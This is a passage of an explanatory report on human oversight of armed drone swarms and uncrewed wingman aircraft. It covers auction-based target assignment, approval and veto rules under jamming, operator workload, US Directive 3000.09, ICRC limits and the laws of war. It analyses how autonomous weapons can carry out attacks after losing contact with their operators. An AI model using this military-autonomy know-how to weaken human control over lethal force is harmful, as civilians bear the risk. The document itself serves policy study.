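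Software can still help a person make this judgment. Sensoy, Masato and colleagues (2010), in *Agent Support for Policy-Driven Mission Planning Under Constraints*, had people plan missions under coded rules with software warnings about violations, with automatic enforcement, and with neither. Warnings suit rules that need judgment because the planner can look at the case and decide, but they only work when the drone is in contact with a planner who can read them.

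### Is a weight a human judgment?

There is a good case that setting the weight at 20 in advance counts as a human decision. Commanders, lawyers and engineers can choose the weight days ahead, compare many cases and write down their reasons, while someone watching a screen during an attack may have only seconds. Every drone with the same settings then applies the same standard, which a reviewer can read later. Commanders already guide subordinates with general orders for situations that neither has seen, and those orders are widely accepted as human decisions.

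The opposing argument is that the number makes it seem that people decided more than they did. Whoever chose 20 had never seen X, and whether a drone attacked X also depended on X's value, a risk estimate from sensor software and how many drones were free. A commander could agree that 20 sounds about right and still be appalled to learn that it sends a second drone to X when the risk is 0.3. A subordinate who receives a general order can recognize a case it wasn't meant for and ask about it, but a formula produces a score for that case too.

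A scoring weight can record a deliberate policy, for example that drones should do safer work first, but not a decision that the advantage of attacking a particular target justified the danger to the people beside it, because nobody made that comparison.

### Old priorities and mixed versions

Priorities can go out of date before a drone's battery runs down. The time discount lowers a task's value at a rate predicted before the flight, so it can't respond to news that a dam has started to leak. Ponda and colleagues simulated drones that replanned every two seconds while the control centre added new tasks and removed finished ones. However, a drone that has lost contact keeps the old list. Planners can give values and weights an expiry time, after which the drone only observes or flies home, but this also stops useful work when nothing has changed.

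An update that reaches only part of the swarm causes a different problem, because CBBA compares bids as if they all used the same scale. Suppose the commander hears of refugees near X and raises the weight on civilian risk from 20 to 60. The risk estimate at X is 0.2, and ten drones are in range.

| | Weight on civilian risk | Score of X | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine drones with the update | 60 | 10 − 12 = −2 | No bid |
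| One drone without it | 20 | 10 − 4 = 6 | Wins X |

The auction gives X to the one drone that missed the order. The drone with the most lenient settings bids highest for a risky task, so the auction tends to choose it. All ten lists then show the same winner, and nothing in the bidding indicates a fault. If each drone instead ran its own copy of the same planner, the missed order would lead to mismatched plans, as any other difference in their data does.

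A version number on every bid would reveal the mismatch. A drone that receives a bid with an old version number could send back the new weights, signed by the control centre, and the sender could then clear its old bids and start again. Only the expiry time helps when a drone is out of contact with the control centre and all other drones.

### Testing and signing off the weights

People can judge choices more easily than weights. Before a mission, the commander could review cases, such as X at a risk of 0.2 against Y, and say which option should come first and which options the swarm should never take. If the software gives a different answer, the weights need changing or the case needs a hard constraint. Engineers can also list the implied limits, such as the risk of 0.5 at which X drops out, and ask whether anyone would defend them.

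Testers should then change each weight slightly and count how often the first choice changes. The bridge and the pumping station would fail this test, so the planner should rank them directly instead of relying on the discount rate. For a hard constraint, testers can give a forbidden task an enormous value, leave every drone free, and check that none takes it. They should repeat the test with lost messages and with one drone holding an old list, because the ban must still hold when the network fails.

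The signed version should name the person responsible for each number, along with the area and period it covers. Engineers can be responsible for the numbers on fuel use, but a commander should be responsible for the weight on civilian risk. An operator might be allowed to add bans in flight but need a new signature to lift one. The signature should also cover the software that estimates risk, because if an update lowers an estimate from 0.3 to 0.2, X moves ahead of Y even though nobody has changed a weight.

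## When can a person still approve or stop an attack?

A commander who approves the weights decides how the swarm should choose before anyone knows what the choices will be. People can also intervene later: when a task is sent to the drones, when the drones have agreed which of them will take it, just before the attack, and, until the last seconds, by recalling the drone. The later a person intervenes, the more they can know about the attack, but the more they depend on a working radio link.

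### Five moments of choice

Suppose the target is a rocket launcher parked beside a farm road.

| Moment | What the person knows | What the link must carry | If the link is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Maps, earlier reports and the swarm's rules | Nothing, because the drones load their orders on the ground | The orders stand, however old they are |
| Task release | The launcher as somebody last saw it, but not which drone will go | The target and the limits on the attack | Drones that miss the message don't have the task |
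| Assignment | Which drone will go, with what weapon, by what route and when | The auction's result and the person's answer | The outcome depends on whether silence counts as yes or no |
| Just before the attack | What the drone's camera shows | A picture and an answer within seconds | The drone has only older approvals to go by |
| Recall | Anything learned since the approval | A short stop order | The attack goes ahead unless the approval has expired |

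Choosing a target before launch works better for a bunker than for a mobile launcher, which may have driven away by the time a drone arrives. If some drones miss the message releasing a task, they don't bid for it, which does little harm. Missing a withdrawal is more dangerous, because those drones keep bidding for a target that the person has taken off the list.

Approval at assignment is awkward because no drone can detect when an auction is over, and a better bid may arrive after the person has answered. In Liu and Zhang's rescue simulation, a person who had to approve every reassignment would have faced 660 requests in a typical mission with online CBBA, but only 19 with CC-OPI, which locks tasks in progress. Approval could also lock the assignment, so that once a person has approved drone A for the launcher, no other drone can outbid it.

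The images a drone sends just before it attacks give a person the best information, but the link is often at its worst then. Hills or buildings can block the signal as the drone descends towards its target, and an opponent has good reason to jam the area around whatever it wants to protect. An image also takes far more data to send than a bid for a task.

At some point on the approach, a person can no longer recall the drone. In Auterion's tank demonstration, the drones flew the last 200 metres autonomously, which would take ten seconds at an assumed speed of 20 metres a second. If the drone still accepts a stop order during that time, a person would have to notice, for example, an approaching bus, decide to stop the attack and get the order through within those ten seconds.

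### Four kinds of approval

The narrowest approval covers one attack by one drone. The person can judge the target, weapon, route and arrival time, but if that drone fails, no other drone can use the approval. If the person instead approves a named target for any drone to attack, the auction can replace a lost drone, but the person no longer knows how or when the attack will happen.

An approval can also cover a class of targets in an area for a set time, such as any rocket launcher in the valley until three o'clock. The link has to work only once, but the person hasn't seen the objects that the drones will attack, and software identifies which ones count as launchers. In the Swarm Forge trial, commanders could reject the proposed attacks on civilian pickups because the drones had to request approval first, which they would not have done under a class approval. The person also doesn't know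 how many attacks the approval allows unless it sets a maximum. A split swarm can exceed that maximum, as it can other limits on a total.

With a right of veto, the drones announce an attack and carry it out unless a person objects in time. This takes less of the person's attention, and on a good link it can work much like approval. But suppose the link is bad and half of all messages fail, nobody repeats them, and each decision needs one message to the person and one back. Both messages get through one time in four, so the drones would carry out three quarters of the attacks the person would have vetoed. If the drones had to wait for approval, they would carry out none of those attacks.

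| Rule | Attacks carried out if the person would agree | Attacks carried out if the person would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Approval required | 25% | 0% |
| Veto | 100% | 75% |

Jamming therefore blocks most attacks if the drones need approval, and most refusals if the person has only a veto.

### An approval passes from drone A to drone B

At 14:00, a person looks at a new picture of the launcher and approves an attack by drone A, which is due to arrive from the north at 14:03. Drone A then develops a battery fault and releases the task. Drone B wins the task and would arrive from the east at 14:12.

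If the approval named A, it doesn't cover B, which has to ask again. If it covered the launcher and any drone, its wording allows B to attack, but the person was judging a three-minute flight. Suppose people pass along the farm road at random, once every 30 minutes on average. The probability that somebody has come by within $t$ minutes of the picture is

$$1 - e^{-t/30},$$

which is about 10% after three minutes and 33% after twelve. The direction matters too. If A misses, its weapon may land in a field, while a miss by B may hit the farmhouse. From the east, a barn may also hide the yard from B's camera. B may carry a larger explosive charge than the one the person had in mind.

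CBBA's lists have no entry for any of this, so the auction treats this handover like any other. For the approval to remain meaningful, its conditions have to travel with the task:

- the picture and description by which B can recognize this launcher, and how far it may have moved
- the time of the picture, and the time after which no drone may attack
- the permitted weapons and directions of approach
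- what must be absent, such as people in the yard, and what B does if it can't tell
- the number of attacks, normally one
- the name and digital signature of the person who approved it

Drones can apply many of these conditions as hard constraints before they bid. If the approval expires at 14:10, B can't bid, but drone C can take the task with a lower score if it would arrive from the north at 14:08. C has to check the conditions again just before the attack, because a headwind could delay it until 14:11.

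The limit of one attack is the hardest condition to keep. If A reports its fault, it can give up the approval in the same message. If A goes silent, B can't tell whether A has crashed or is about to strike. Expiry times can stop them from attacking at the same time, even if every message fails. For example, A's permission could end at 14:05 and no other drone's begin before 14:06, provided their clocks differ by less than a minute. However, A may have already destroyed the launcher and itself at 14:03, and B could then find rescuers at the wreck. B should therefore ask a person for a new approval if it takes over after A goes silent.

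### What a drone does when the link fails

An armed drone also needs a rule that sets how long it waits for a signal from the person before treating the link as lost, and what it does then.

| Default | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return | No attack takes place without a link | A jammer can send the whole swarm home |
| Wait | The person can still decide if the link returns | The drone uses up its battery while its information gets older |
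| Continue with everything | The mission goes on | Drones may attack targets that no person has chosen, and nobody can stop them |
| Continue only with approved tasks | Drones attack only what a person has approved | Nobody can stop those attacks before the approvals expire |

The default action for a drone that loses contact can differ by task, so that it continues a survey but holds back from an attack. A drone that waits needs another rule for when its battery runs low.

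A drone that loses contact with the person may still reach its teammates, and a teammate that has a link can pass on a stop order. If the whole group loses contact, no stop order can reach it, but its auction can keep moving an approved target from drone to drone. A cautious design would freeze the assignment of approved attacks in such a group, so that a drone may carry out its own attack but not take over another's.

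An expiry time limits how long an outdated approval can do harm. It should count from when the picture was taken, because the picture may already be several minutes old when the person approves the attack. On the farm road, a person who accepts a 10% chance that somebody has come by since the picture was taken should set the limit at a little over three minutes. An approval for an isolated bunker could last much longer.

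Short time limits on approvals are hard to combine with planned meetings. In the earlier schedule, a cancellation could take 20 minutes to reach drone C. An approval that expires after three minutes removes most of the danger that C will attack before the cancellation arrives, but it also means that C can attack only in the first few minutes after receiving an approval.

### How many attacks can one person judge?

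US civil rules allow one person to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering and operations. Military projects aim for one person to handle many more. *GURU* also summarizes field studies from the OFFSET programme in which one person could supervise 100 robots of different kinds, but the measured workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold.

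Researchers estimate how many drones one person can handle with a measure called fan-out. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality display for supervising drone fleets, explains that it uses activity time and interaction time. In its simplest form,

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{\text{activity time}}{\text{interaction time}}.$$

Activity time is how long a drone can work before it needs attention again, and interaction time is how long a person spends on it each time. If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every ten minutes, one person can handle 20 drones.

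A person can review each attack only if the approval requests are spread out, and they may come all at once. If 12 drones reach their targets within two minutes and each approval takes 30 seconds, the person can judge four attacks in time. The other eight drones have to wait, or the person approves their attacks without reviewing them properly. A pilot who supervises drones while flying has even less time for each one.

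Hunt, Landowska and colleagues tested how well people keep track of a swarm whose size changes in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026). They showed 34 people recruited online seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared during each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. When the swarm grew or shrank by two drones between clips, accuracy hardly changed, although small reductions tended to leave the workload higher than no change did. When the swarm grew by eight drones, accuracy was lower than when viewers had just seen a swarm of the same size. A supervisor who suddenly takes over a colleague's drones may therefore miss more at first.

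The task involved only watching, and Hunt and colleagues note that software can do most of the watching. They expect operators to spend more time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. They also consider it impractical to give a single limit on the swarm size a person can manage, because the limit varies so much with the task, the interface and the swarm's behaviour.

An experiment by Cummings and Guerlain, published in 2007, tested a task closer to approving assignments. In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles in flight and redirected them to urgent targets. Performance and situational awareness were significantly worse with 16 missiles.

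None of these experiments measured how often a person with only seconds to decide catches a bad assignment recommended by the software. The Swarm Forge commanders did reject bad proposals, but a civilian pickup outside the area of operations is fairly easy to recognize as a bad target. It would be harder to notice that the target is correct but the picture is eight minutes old.

The display influences that judgment. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study mainly of civil disaster response, Longo (2026) points out that software has already filtered, scored and ranked what operators see. Longo warns that when oversight rules become on-screen prompts, operators can remain formally responsible while losing the practical means to interrupt or disagree. Alongside the approval button, the screen should therefore show how old the picture is, what has changed since the last approval and what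 the drone can't see.

### What US policy requires

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for keeping the "appropriate levels" wording from the 2012 version without clarifying it.

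The directive's definitions are more precise, and they treat the four kinds of approval differently. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, though its software may rank those targets and time the shot. A swarm can therefore count as semi-autonomous under US policy if a person selects ten targets and the drones choose six of them by bidding, a case that the general definition left unclear. It can also count as semi-autonomous if a person names a launcher and any drone may attack it.

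Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if its operator approves only a class of targets. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. A swarm that may attack any launcher in the valley is therefore an autonomous weapon system, and so is one that selects its own targets subject to a veto, which the directive calls "operator-supervised". Three senior officials must approve most such systems before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this requirement in cases of urgent military need.

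Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must also complete attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If they can't, they must break off the attack or get further input from the operator. If the commander meant the attack on the launcher to be over by 14:10, B may not continue at 14:12 without further input. With the link down, B can't get that input, so it has to break off.

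The Department of Defense's 2012 version of *DoDD 3000.09* required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost communications did not select and engage targets that no authorized operator had selected beforehand. The 2023 version omits this rule. Its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon implies much the same limit, but a system approved as autonomous may have a mode that lets it engage targets no operator has selected.

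The directive may soon change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline had passed by the end of September, but no new version appears to be public. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, told Breaking Defense that he saw "a lot more continuity here than change" in the memorandum, but the safeguards will depend on the new directive's wording. Congress may also add requirements. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate bill contains detailed rules and a House version leaves more to the Pentagon, but it is uncertain whether such rules will pass.

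### The limits urged by the Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants binding international rules that go further. In 2021, it recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For the rest, it proposed four kinds of limit:

- on targets, for example only objects that are military by nature
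- on how long, over what area and on what scale the weapon operates
- on the situations of use, for example only where there are no civilians or civilian objects
- on the way people and machines work together, so that a person can supervise the weapon effectively and intervene or switch it off in time

The approval to attack any launcher in the valley would probably meet the ICRC's proposed limit on targets, since a rocket launcher is military by nature. The approval sets an end time and an area, but doesn't limit the number of attacks. It could fail anyway because of the farm beside the road. If the swarm then lost its link and carried on, nobody could intervene in time, so the expiry time alone would not satisfy the proposal.

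### Is control over the whole swarm enough?

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli consider direct control of each robot in a swarm impossible and counterproductive. They conclude that human involvement must shift to the swarm as a whole to remain effective. They think machines that coordinate among themselves may escape human control in some circumstances, but not inevitably. People can still set the area, the targets, the hours, the number of attacks and what the swarm does by default when a link is lost. The supervision experiments support part of this argument, since a person responsible for 100 robots can't follow each one.

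The objection is that a person can control all of these settings without anyone judging the particular attack. If B strikes the launcher at 14:12 under a class approval, the commander has decided that launchers in the valley are targets that afternoon, but nobody has considered whether this launcher was worth attacking with somebody on the road beside it. The ICRC's limits on time, area and scale are partly meant to let a person judge a specific attack, and control over the swarm as a whole doesn't guarantee that.

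The objection is convincing for attacks but much less so for a swarm's other tasks. One person can't steer 100 drones, but may well have time to judge each attack if those drones make only five in an hour. The number of people a swarm needs therefore depends more on how many attacks need a decision at once than on how many drones it has. Commanders can leave searching and flying to the swarm while limiting how many drones may wait for approval at once.

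Such a limit slows the attack and lets some targets escape. In defence against a salvo of incoming missiles, there may be no time to apply it. Directive 3000.09 exempts operator-supervised systems from senior review when they defend bases or crewed vehicles against such attacks, as long as they select only materiel targets, not people.

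## What does the pilot decide when a crewed aircraft leads uncrewed ones?

The US Air Force uses the term collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) for uncrewed jets that fly with a crewed fighter and take tasks from its pilot. Nobody can follow each of a hundred small drones, but a pilot who leads two or three CCA has fewer machines to watch, knows air combat and may be flying close by.

Losing one of these uncrewed aircraft matters more than losing a small drone from a swarm. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) reports that the first US models cost about a third as much as an F-35A fighter, which averages around $83 million, so each costs roughly $28 million. They also carry few weapons. One model, the YFQ-44A, currently has one mounting point under each wing, according to Trevithick (2026), in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First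 AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. With one missile on each mounting point, an accidental second shot at the same target would use half the aircraft's load.

A pilot flying close to the drones can use a direct radio link, but the pilot of a stealth fighter may prefer not to transmit. At an assumed speed of 250 metres a second, a drone covers 75 kilometres during five minutes of radio silence.

### From steering to "defend this formation"

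The pilot can hand over more or less of the work:

| Level | Example | What the link carries | What the drone's software settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | "Turn left and climb" | A constant stream of commands, and enough data back to steer by | How to move the rudder and flaps |
| Route | "Fly through these points" | One list, and any changes | How to fly from point to point |
| Task | "Search this area" | The area and time limits, then reports of what the drone finds | The search pattern and what to report |
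| Attack | "Engage this aircraft" | The target and the limits on the attack | The approach and the moment of launch |
| Goal | "Defend this formation" | One order, then perhaps nothing | What counts as a threat, and which drone responds |

One flight can include several levels. In an early 2026 test, the pilot of an F-22 fighter directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an older drone that stands in for a CCA. The pilot had it manoeuvre, change its waypoints, fly a patrol and carry out simulated engagements, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026).

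The biggest step is the last one, from "engage this aircraft" to "defend this formation". The pilot chooses the target in the first order, but the software chooses it in the second unless the order also requires the drone to ask before firing. Under Directive 3000.09, that requirement can determine whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon system, but it also means the drone needs a working link just as an opponent approaches.

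### What fits through a narrow link

Suppose a 200-byte task order contains the corners of an area, altitude and time limits, a target number and a digital signature. Suppose also that the link carries 10,000 bits a second and the drone's video needs four million.

| Message | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Task order | 200 bytes | 0.16 seconds |
| One still picture | 100,000 bytes | 80 seconds |
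| One second of video | 500,000 bytes | Almost 7 minutes |

Ten seconds of video take up as much data as 25,000 task orders. Like task orders, steering commands would fit through the link, since ten a second at 20 bytes each would use less than a fifth of its capacity. But the pilot would be steering without video and could not keep radio silence, because the commands would have to be sent continuously.

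If the link can carry only orders and short replies, the drone might report "hostile fighter, 92%". The pilot can't check whether the sensor image shows a fighter, or whether an airliner is flying behind it. After a search, the pilot can't tell whether the drone found nothing because the area is empty or because its sensor was faulty. A still picture would help, but in the 80 seconds it takes to arrive, a target flying at 250 metres a second moves 20 kilometres.

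### What the US Air Force has flown

In June 2026, the Air Force gave production contracts to General Atomics, which built the YFQ-42A prototype, and Anduril, which built the YFQ-44A prototype. The Air Force wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). A YFQ-42A crashed in the California desert in the spring, and the type stayed on the ground for a month.

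The aircraft and the software that carries out the pilot's orders can come from different companies. In February 2026, Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew the YFQ-42A for more than four hours under the direction of an operator on the ground (Military Times, 2026). Anduril's YFQ-44A flew with Shield AI's Hivemind and switched to Anduril's own Lattice in the air (Cranny-Evans, 2026, *Anduril's YFQ-44A completes test flight with Hivemind from Shield AI*).

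Such changes are possible because the Air Force has set a common standard, the government reference architecture (A-GRA), for connecting mission software to aircraft. According to Army Recognition, the aim is to run the best algorithms on any aircraft that meets the standard, without lock-in by any manufacturer. Two programs that use the standard could still rank approaching aircraft differently when given the same order to defend a formation. A pilot who has trained with one program therefore needs to know which one each drone is running, especially if the drones have to divide work among themselves.

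The tests so far have added one element at a time:

| Date | Test | Who directed the drone |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Mock combat mission with an MQ-20 | F-22 pilot |
| February 2026 | First YFQ-42A flight with Sidekick | Operator on the ground |
| May 2026 (announced) | MQ-20 controlled over a satellite link | F-35 pilot |
| July 2026 | YFQ-44A fires an AIM-120 air-to-air missile | An operator, but not a fighter pilot in flight |
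| October 2026 | YFQ-44A carries out simulated combat tasks | F-22 pilot |

TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes the first of these flights, and MOAA's *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* describes the satellite test. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the October 2026 flight was the first in which a fighter pilot controlled a CCA in the air, so the operator who ordered the July shot can't have been a pilot in a nearby fighter. The July shot tested the steps from order to launch, but not whether a pilot can judge an attack while flying a fighter.

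In two more tests in November, the YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 from its internal weapons bay, and Hivemind flew several CCAs in formation for the first time, using tactics for air combat beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Flying in formation doesn't require aircraft to divide targets among themselves, so the second test is not evidence that they can.

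Both US missiles were fired at a "digital target", which existed only as data. Turkey and Australia had already used real target drones in December 2025. Turkey's Kizilelma launched two missiles, one of them at a target drone, and an Australian Boeing-built MQ-28 Ghost Bat hit a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120. The MQ-28 also joined a large Pacific exercise in 2026, before any US CCA had taken part in one. A real target tests the missile and the sensors more fully, but when it is the only target on the range, the drone doesn't have to tell a hostile aircraft from a civilian one.

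The US aircraft are now catching up. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew to Florida in early December for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, whose unit experiments with the drones, said in September that this would be the first live demonstration of all the steps in an attack, from start to finish. One of his questions was whether "the button I push to say 'target'" works properly.

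### Who authorizes the weapon?

In *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, its statement on the July shot, the U.S. Air Force says that Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In an earlier statement, quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), the service said that "a human retains authority over weapons release decisions" throughout development and testing.

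In the same July statement, however, Gen. Dale White said the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". UK Defence Journal reconciles the two by saying that a person sets the parameters and authorizes the attack, and the aircraft then carries out parts of the sequence automatically.

Anduril's account of the July test fits this division. The software received a target track, a continuously updated estimate of a target's position and movement. An operator ordered the aircraft to engage the target, and the aircraft fired. The operator's decision is clear in this case because there was only one track and one order.

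The pilot's role would be less clear if the parameters were "any hostile aircraft that comes within 50 kilometres of us". A person would still have set them, and the software would be following an order, but no person would have picked the aircraft it fired at. The official wording doesn't specify how wide the parameters may be, so the order could be "engage this aircraft" or "defend this formation".

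The Air Force also says that the operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times". During radio silence, that can only be true if it means the drone follows orders it already has, because the pilot can't change them without breaking the silence.

### When one of three aircraft is lost

Suppose a fighter pilot leads drones A, B and C. At 14:00, the pilot orders A to search the airspace to the north and B to guard the fighter's western side. C must watch the east and, before 14:10, attack a hostile aircraft the pilot has identified there. At 14:04, an opponent shoots C down.

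| What C's loss leaves open | Can A and B settle it under existing orders? |
|---|---|
| Watching the east | Yes, if the pilot gave the search areas to the group and not to single aircraft |
| Attacking the identified aircraft | Only if the pilot approved the target for any drone and every limit still holds |
| Leaving the west unguarded so that B can attack | Only if the pilot ranked the attack above guarding the fighter |
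| Attacking whatever shot C down | No, because the pilot has not identified it |

A can take over the search without the pilot's approval. If it divides its time equally, the gap between looks at each area doubles, for example from two minutes to four. The pilot should hear about the longer gap.

The attack is harder to reassign because, even with a valid approval and the right missile, B can't tell whether C fired before it was lost, the same problem as with the rocket launcher. B would also have to leave the western side, exposing the pilot to an attack from there. A poor reassignment could therefore kill the pilot, whereas in a swarm of small drones it would lose a task or a drone. An auction could include that danger as a penalty in B's score, but only the pilot knows how much risk the mission is worth at that moment.

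During radio silence, A and B might not know that C is gone. They could treat a missed check-in as a loss when planning the search, but not when planning the attack.

With so few aircraft, the pilot can settle much of this before take-off. If one of three drones is lost, the other two can divide three tasks in eight ways, which makes 24 cases across the three possible losses. A pilot and a planner could rule out most of them in a briefing and agree, for example, that drone B never leaves the west without permission. With ten drones and ten tasks, losing a single drone leaves about 3.5 billion ways to divide the work. Even with three drones, preparing all 24 cases would not cover an opponent nobody expected.

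For the rest, A can send the pilot a short message: "C lost. A covers north and east. B can attack by 14:09 but leaves west open." The message fits through the narrow link and describes the choice the pilot has to make. It doesn't include a new picture of the target, so the pilot has to rely on the identification from 14:00 or on the fighter's own sensors.

### How much attention can the pilot spare?

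The best argument for putting a pilot in charge is that the pilot can check some things without the drone's video. If the fighter's own radar also tracks the target, the pilot can compare the target's position and speed on radar with the few numbers in the drone's report. The pilot may also have heard on the radio that a friendly aircraft is crossing the area, and can recognize when an order given five minutes ago no longer makes sense.

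This check works only within range of the fighter's sensors. According to Trevithick, the Air Force also wants CCAs to extend the sensor reach of the fighters they accompany. When a drone flies ahead and finds something the fighter can't detect, the pilot depends on the drone's report just as an operator on the ground would.

The pilot also has an aircraft to fly and may be under attack. Lt. Gen. Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, said on December 1, 2026 that cognitive load was already "literally overwhelming" operators. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) also quotes him as saying, about connecting everything, "I think we risk drowning people in the data". The article cites earlier proposals for three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter.

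As a rough estimate, if each drone needs 30 seconds of attention every ten minutes, as in the earlier fan-out example, a full-time supervisor can handle 20 drones, while a pilot who can spare only one minute in ten can handle two. Three drones would need a minute and a half of every ten, and eight would need four minutes. To fit eight into one minute, the pilot would have to deal with each drone in seven and a half seconds, including any attack it proposes.

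The experiments don't yet show which of these numbers is realistic. The US Navy personnel in the missile study weren't also flying an aircraft. The cockpit demonstrations of 2025 and 2026 involved pilots in flight, but each pilot directed only one drone. After the first demonstration, Lockheed Martin (2025), which makes the F-22, praised the "simple and intuitive interfaces". A pilot who finds an interface simple with one drone can still be overloaded with three. A useful test would count how many bad proposals pilots accept as the number of drones rises.

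Cropsey also wants the interface to be simple, so that deciding what to shoot becomes "largely intuitive". That would save the pilot's attention, but simplifying a screen means leaving information out. A pilot who sees a red symbol and a "target" button can decide in two seconds, but most of the judgment then lies in the software that coloured the symbol red. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall expects simulations and exercises to build trust between operators and CCAs. Those exercises should include false targets, because pilots also need to learn when not to trust the drones.

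As with a swarm, pilots could leave the searching and flying to the drones and order them to hold fire whenever nobody has time to answer. In a long-range fight, however, holding fire can mean losing an aircraft. A second crew member or an operator on the ground could judge the attacks instead. The ground operator would have more time but would need a longer link, and the short link was one of the main reasons for putting a nearby pilot in charge.

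## Who decides on an attack in law when the choice is spread across machines?

A pilot who orders a drone to engage a particular aircraft has decided on an attack, but it is harder to say who decided when drones find a target themselves and settle by auction which of them strikes it. The main treaty text is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", and Article 57 places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Article 57 doesn't define deciding, though the plural "those" allows for more than one person. The United States, Israel and Turkey haven't joined the Protocol, but its basic rules on attacks bind them as customary law.

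Distinction means attackers may aim at fighters and military objectives but never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions are the practical steps attackers take to follow both rules. Under Article 57, planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low. If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive.

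States have disagreed about who holds these duties. Switzerland joined the Protocol with a reservation that only commanders of battalions and larger units held the main duties, but withdrew the reservation in 2005. The United Kingdom declared in 1998 that the duty to cancel an attack applies only to people who have the authority and the practical possibility to cancel it. On that reading, nobody has a duty to cancel a swarm's attack while the swarm is out of contact.

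### One strike in the valley

Suppose a commander launches a swarm at 13:30 to search a valley. At 13:50, an operator approves attacks on any rocket launcher there until 15:00. The link fails at 14:05. Drones A and B then find a launcher beside a farm. B makes the higher bid and destroys the launcher at 14:12. The blast kills two farm workers in the yard.

| | What they knew | What they could change |
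|---|---|---|
| Commander who launched | The mission, the terrain and how poor the links might be | Whether to launch, with how many drones and under what limits |
| Officer who set the weights two days earlier | How the swarm would trade risk against target value in general | The weights and the hard constraints |
| Operator who approved the area | Pictures of the valley from that morning, but not of this launcher | The area, the hours and the type of target, until 14:05 |
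| Developer | Error rates in testing and what the software does when a link fails | The software, up to its delivery a year earlier |
| Drones A and B | Camera pictures of the launcher and the yard, and each other's bids | Nothing outside their programmed rules |

Only the drones had a current picture of the yard, and drones have no legal duties. The December 2025 draft by the UN's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, states that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

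The scope of the auction still matters legally. If a person had named this launcher, the auction would have chosen only the drone, and with it the warhead and the direction of approach, which are part of the methods of attack that Article 57 covers. Under the operator's wider approval, the drones' software also had to verify the target. If ten launchers qualify but the swarm has only six drones, the auction also picks which six to attack. The rule that an attacker must choose, among similar objectives, the one that endangers civilians least then applies to a choice that no person makes. If the score has no term for danger to civilians, drone B may take the launcher beside the farm because it is two minutes nearer than one in an empty field, a result that the people who chose the formula could have foreseen.

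### The person who sent the swarm

One answer is that the person who launched the system always decides. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, argued along these lines in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013). People program the weapon and a commander chooses to use it, so a person remains responsible even if nobody controls the particular engagement. This keeps commanders from using complicated software to avoid responsibility. It also fits older law on weapons that act after a delay. The 1987 Red Cross commentary on the Protocol records the view that a mine becomes an attack when it directly endangers someone, by which time the soldier who laid it may be far away.

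But the person who launches a swarm may not be the one who decides to attack. In the valley, the commander sent the drones to search, and the operator allowed them to attack twenty minutes later. In another unit, a technician might press the launch button without knowing the mission. The position is more convincing if the person who decides is whoever authorized the swarm to use force. Here, that means the operator and any commander who ordered or accepted that approval.

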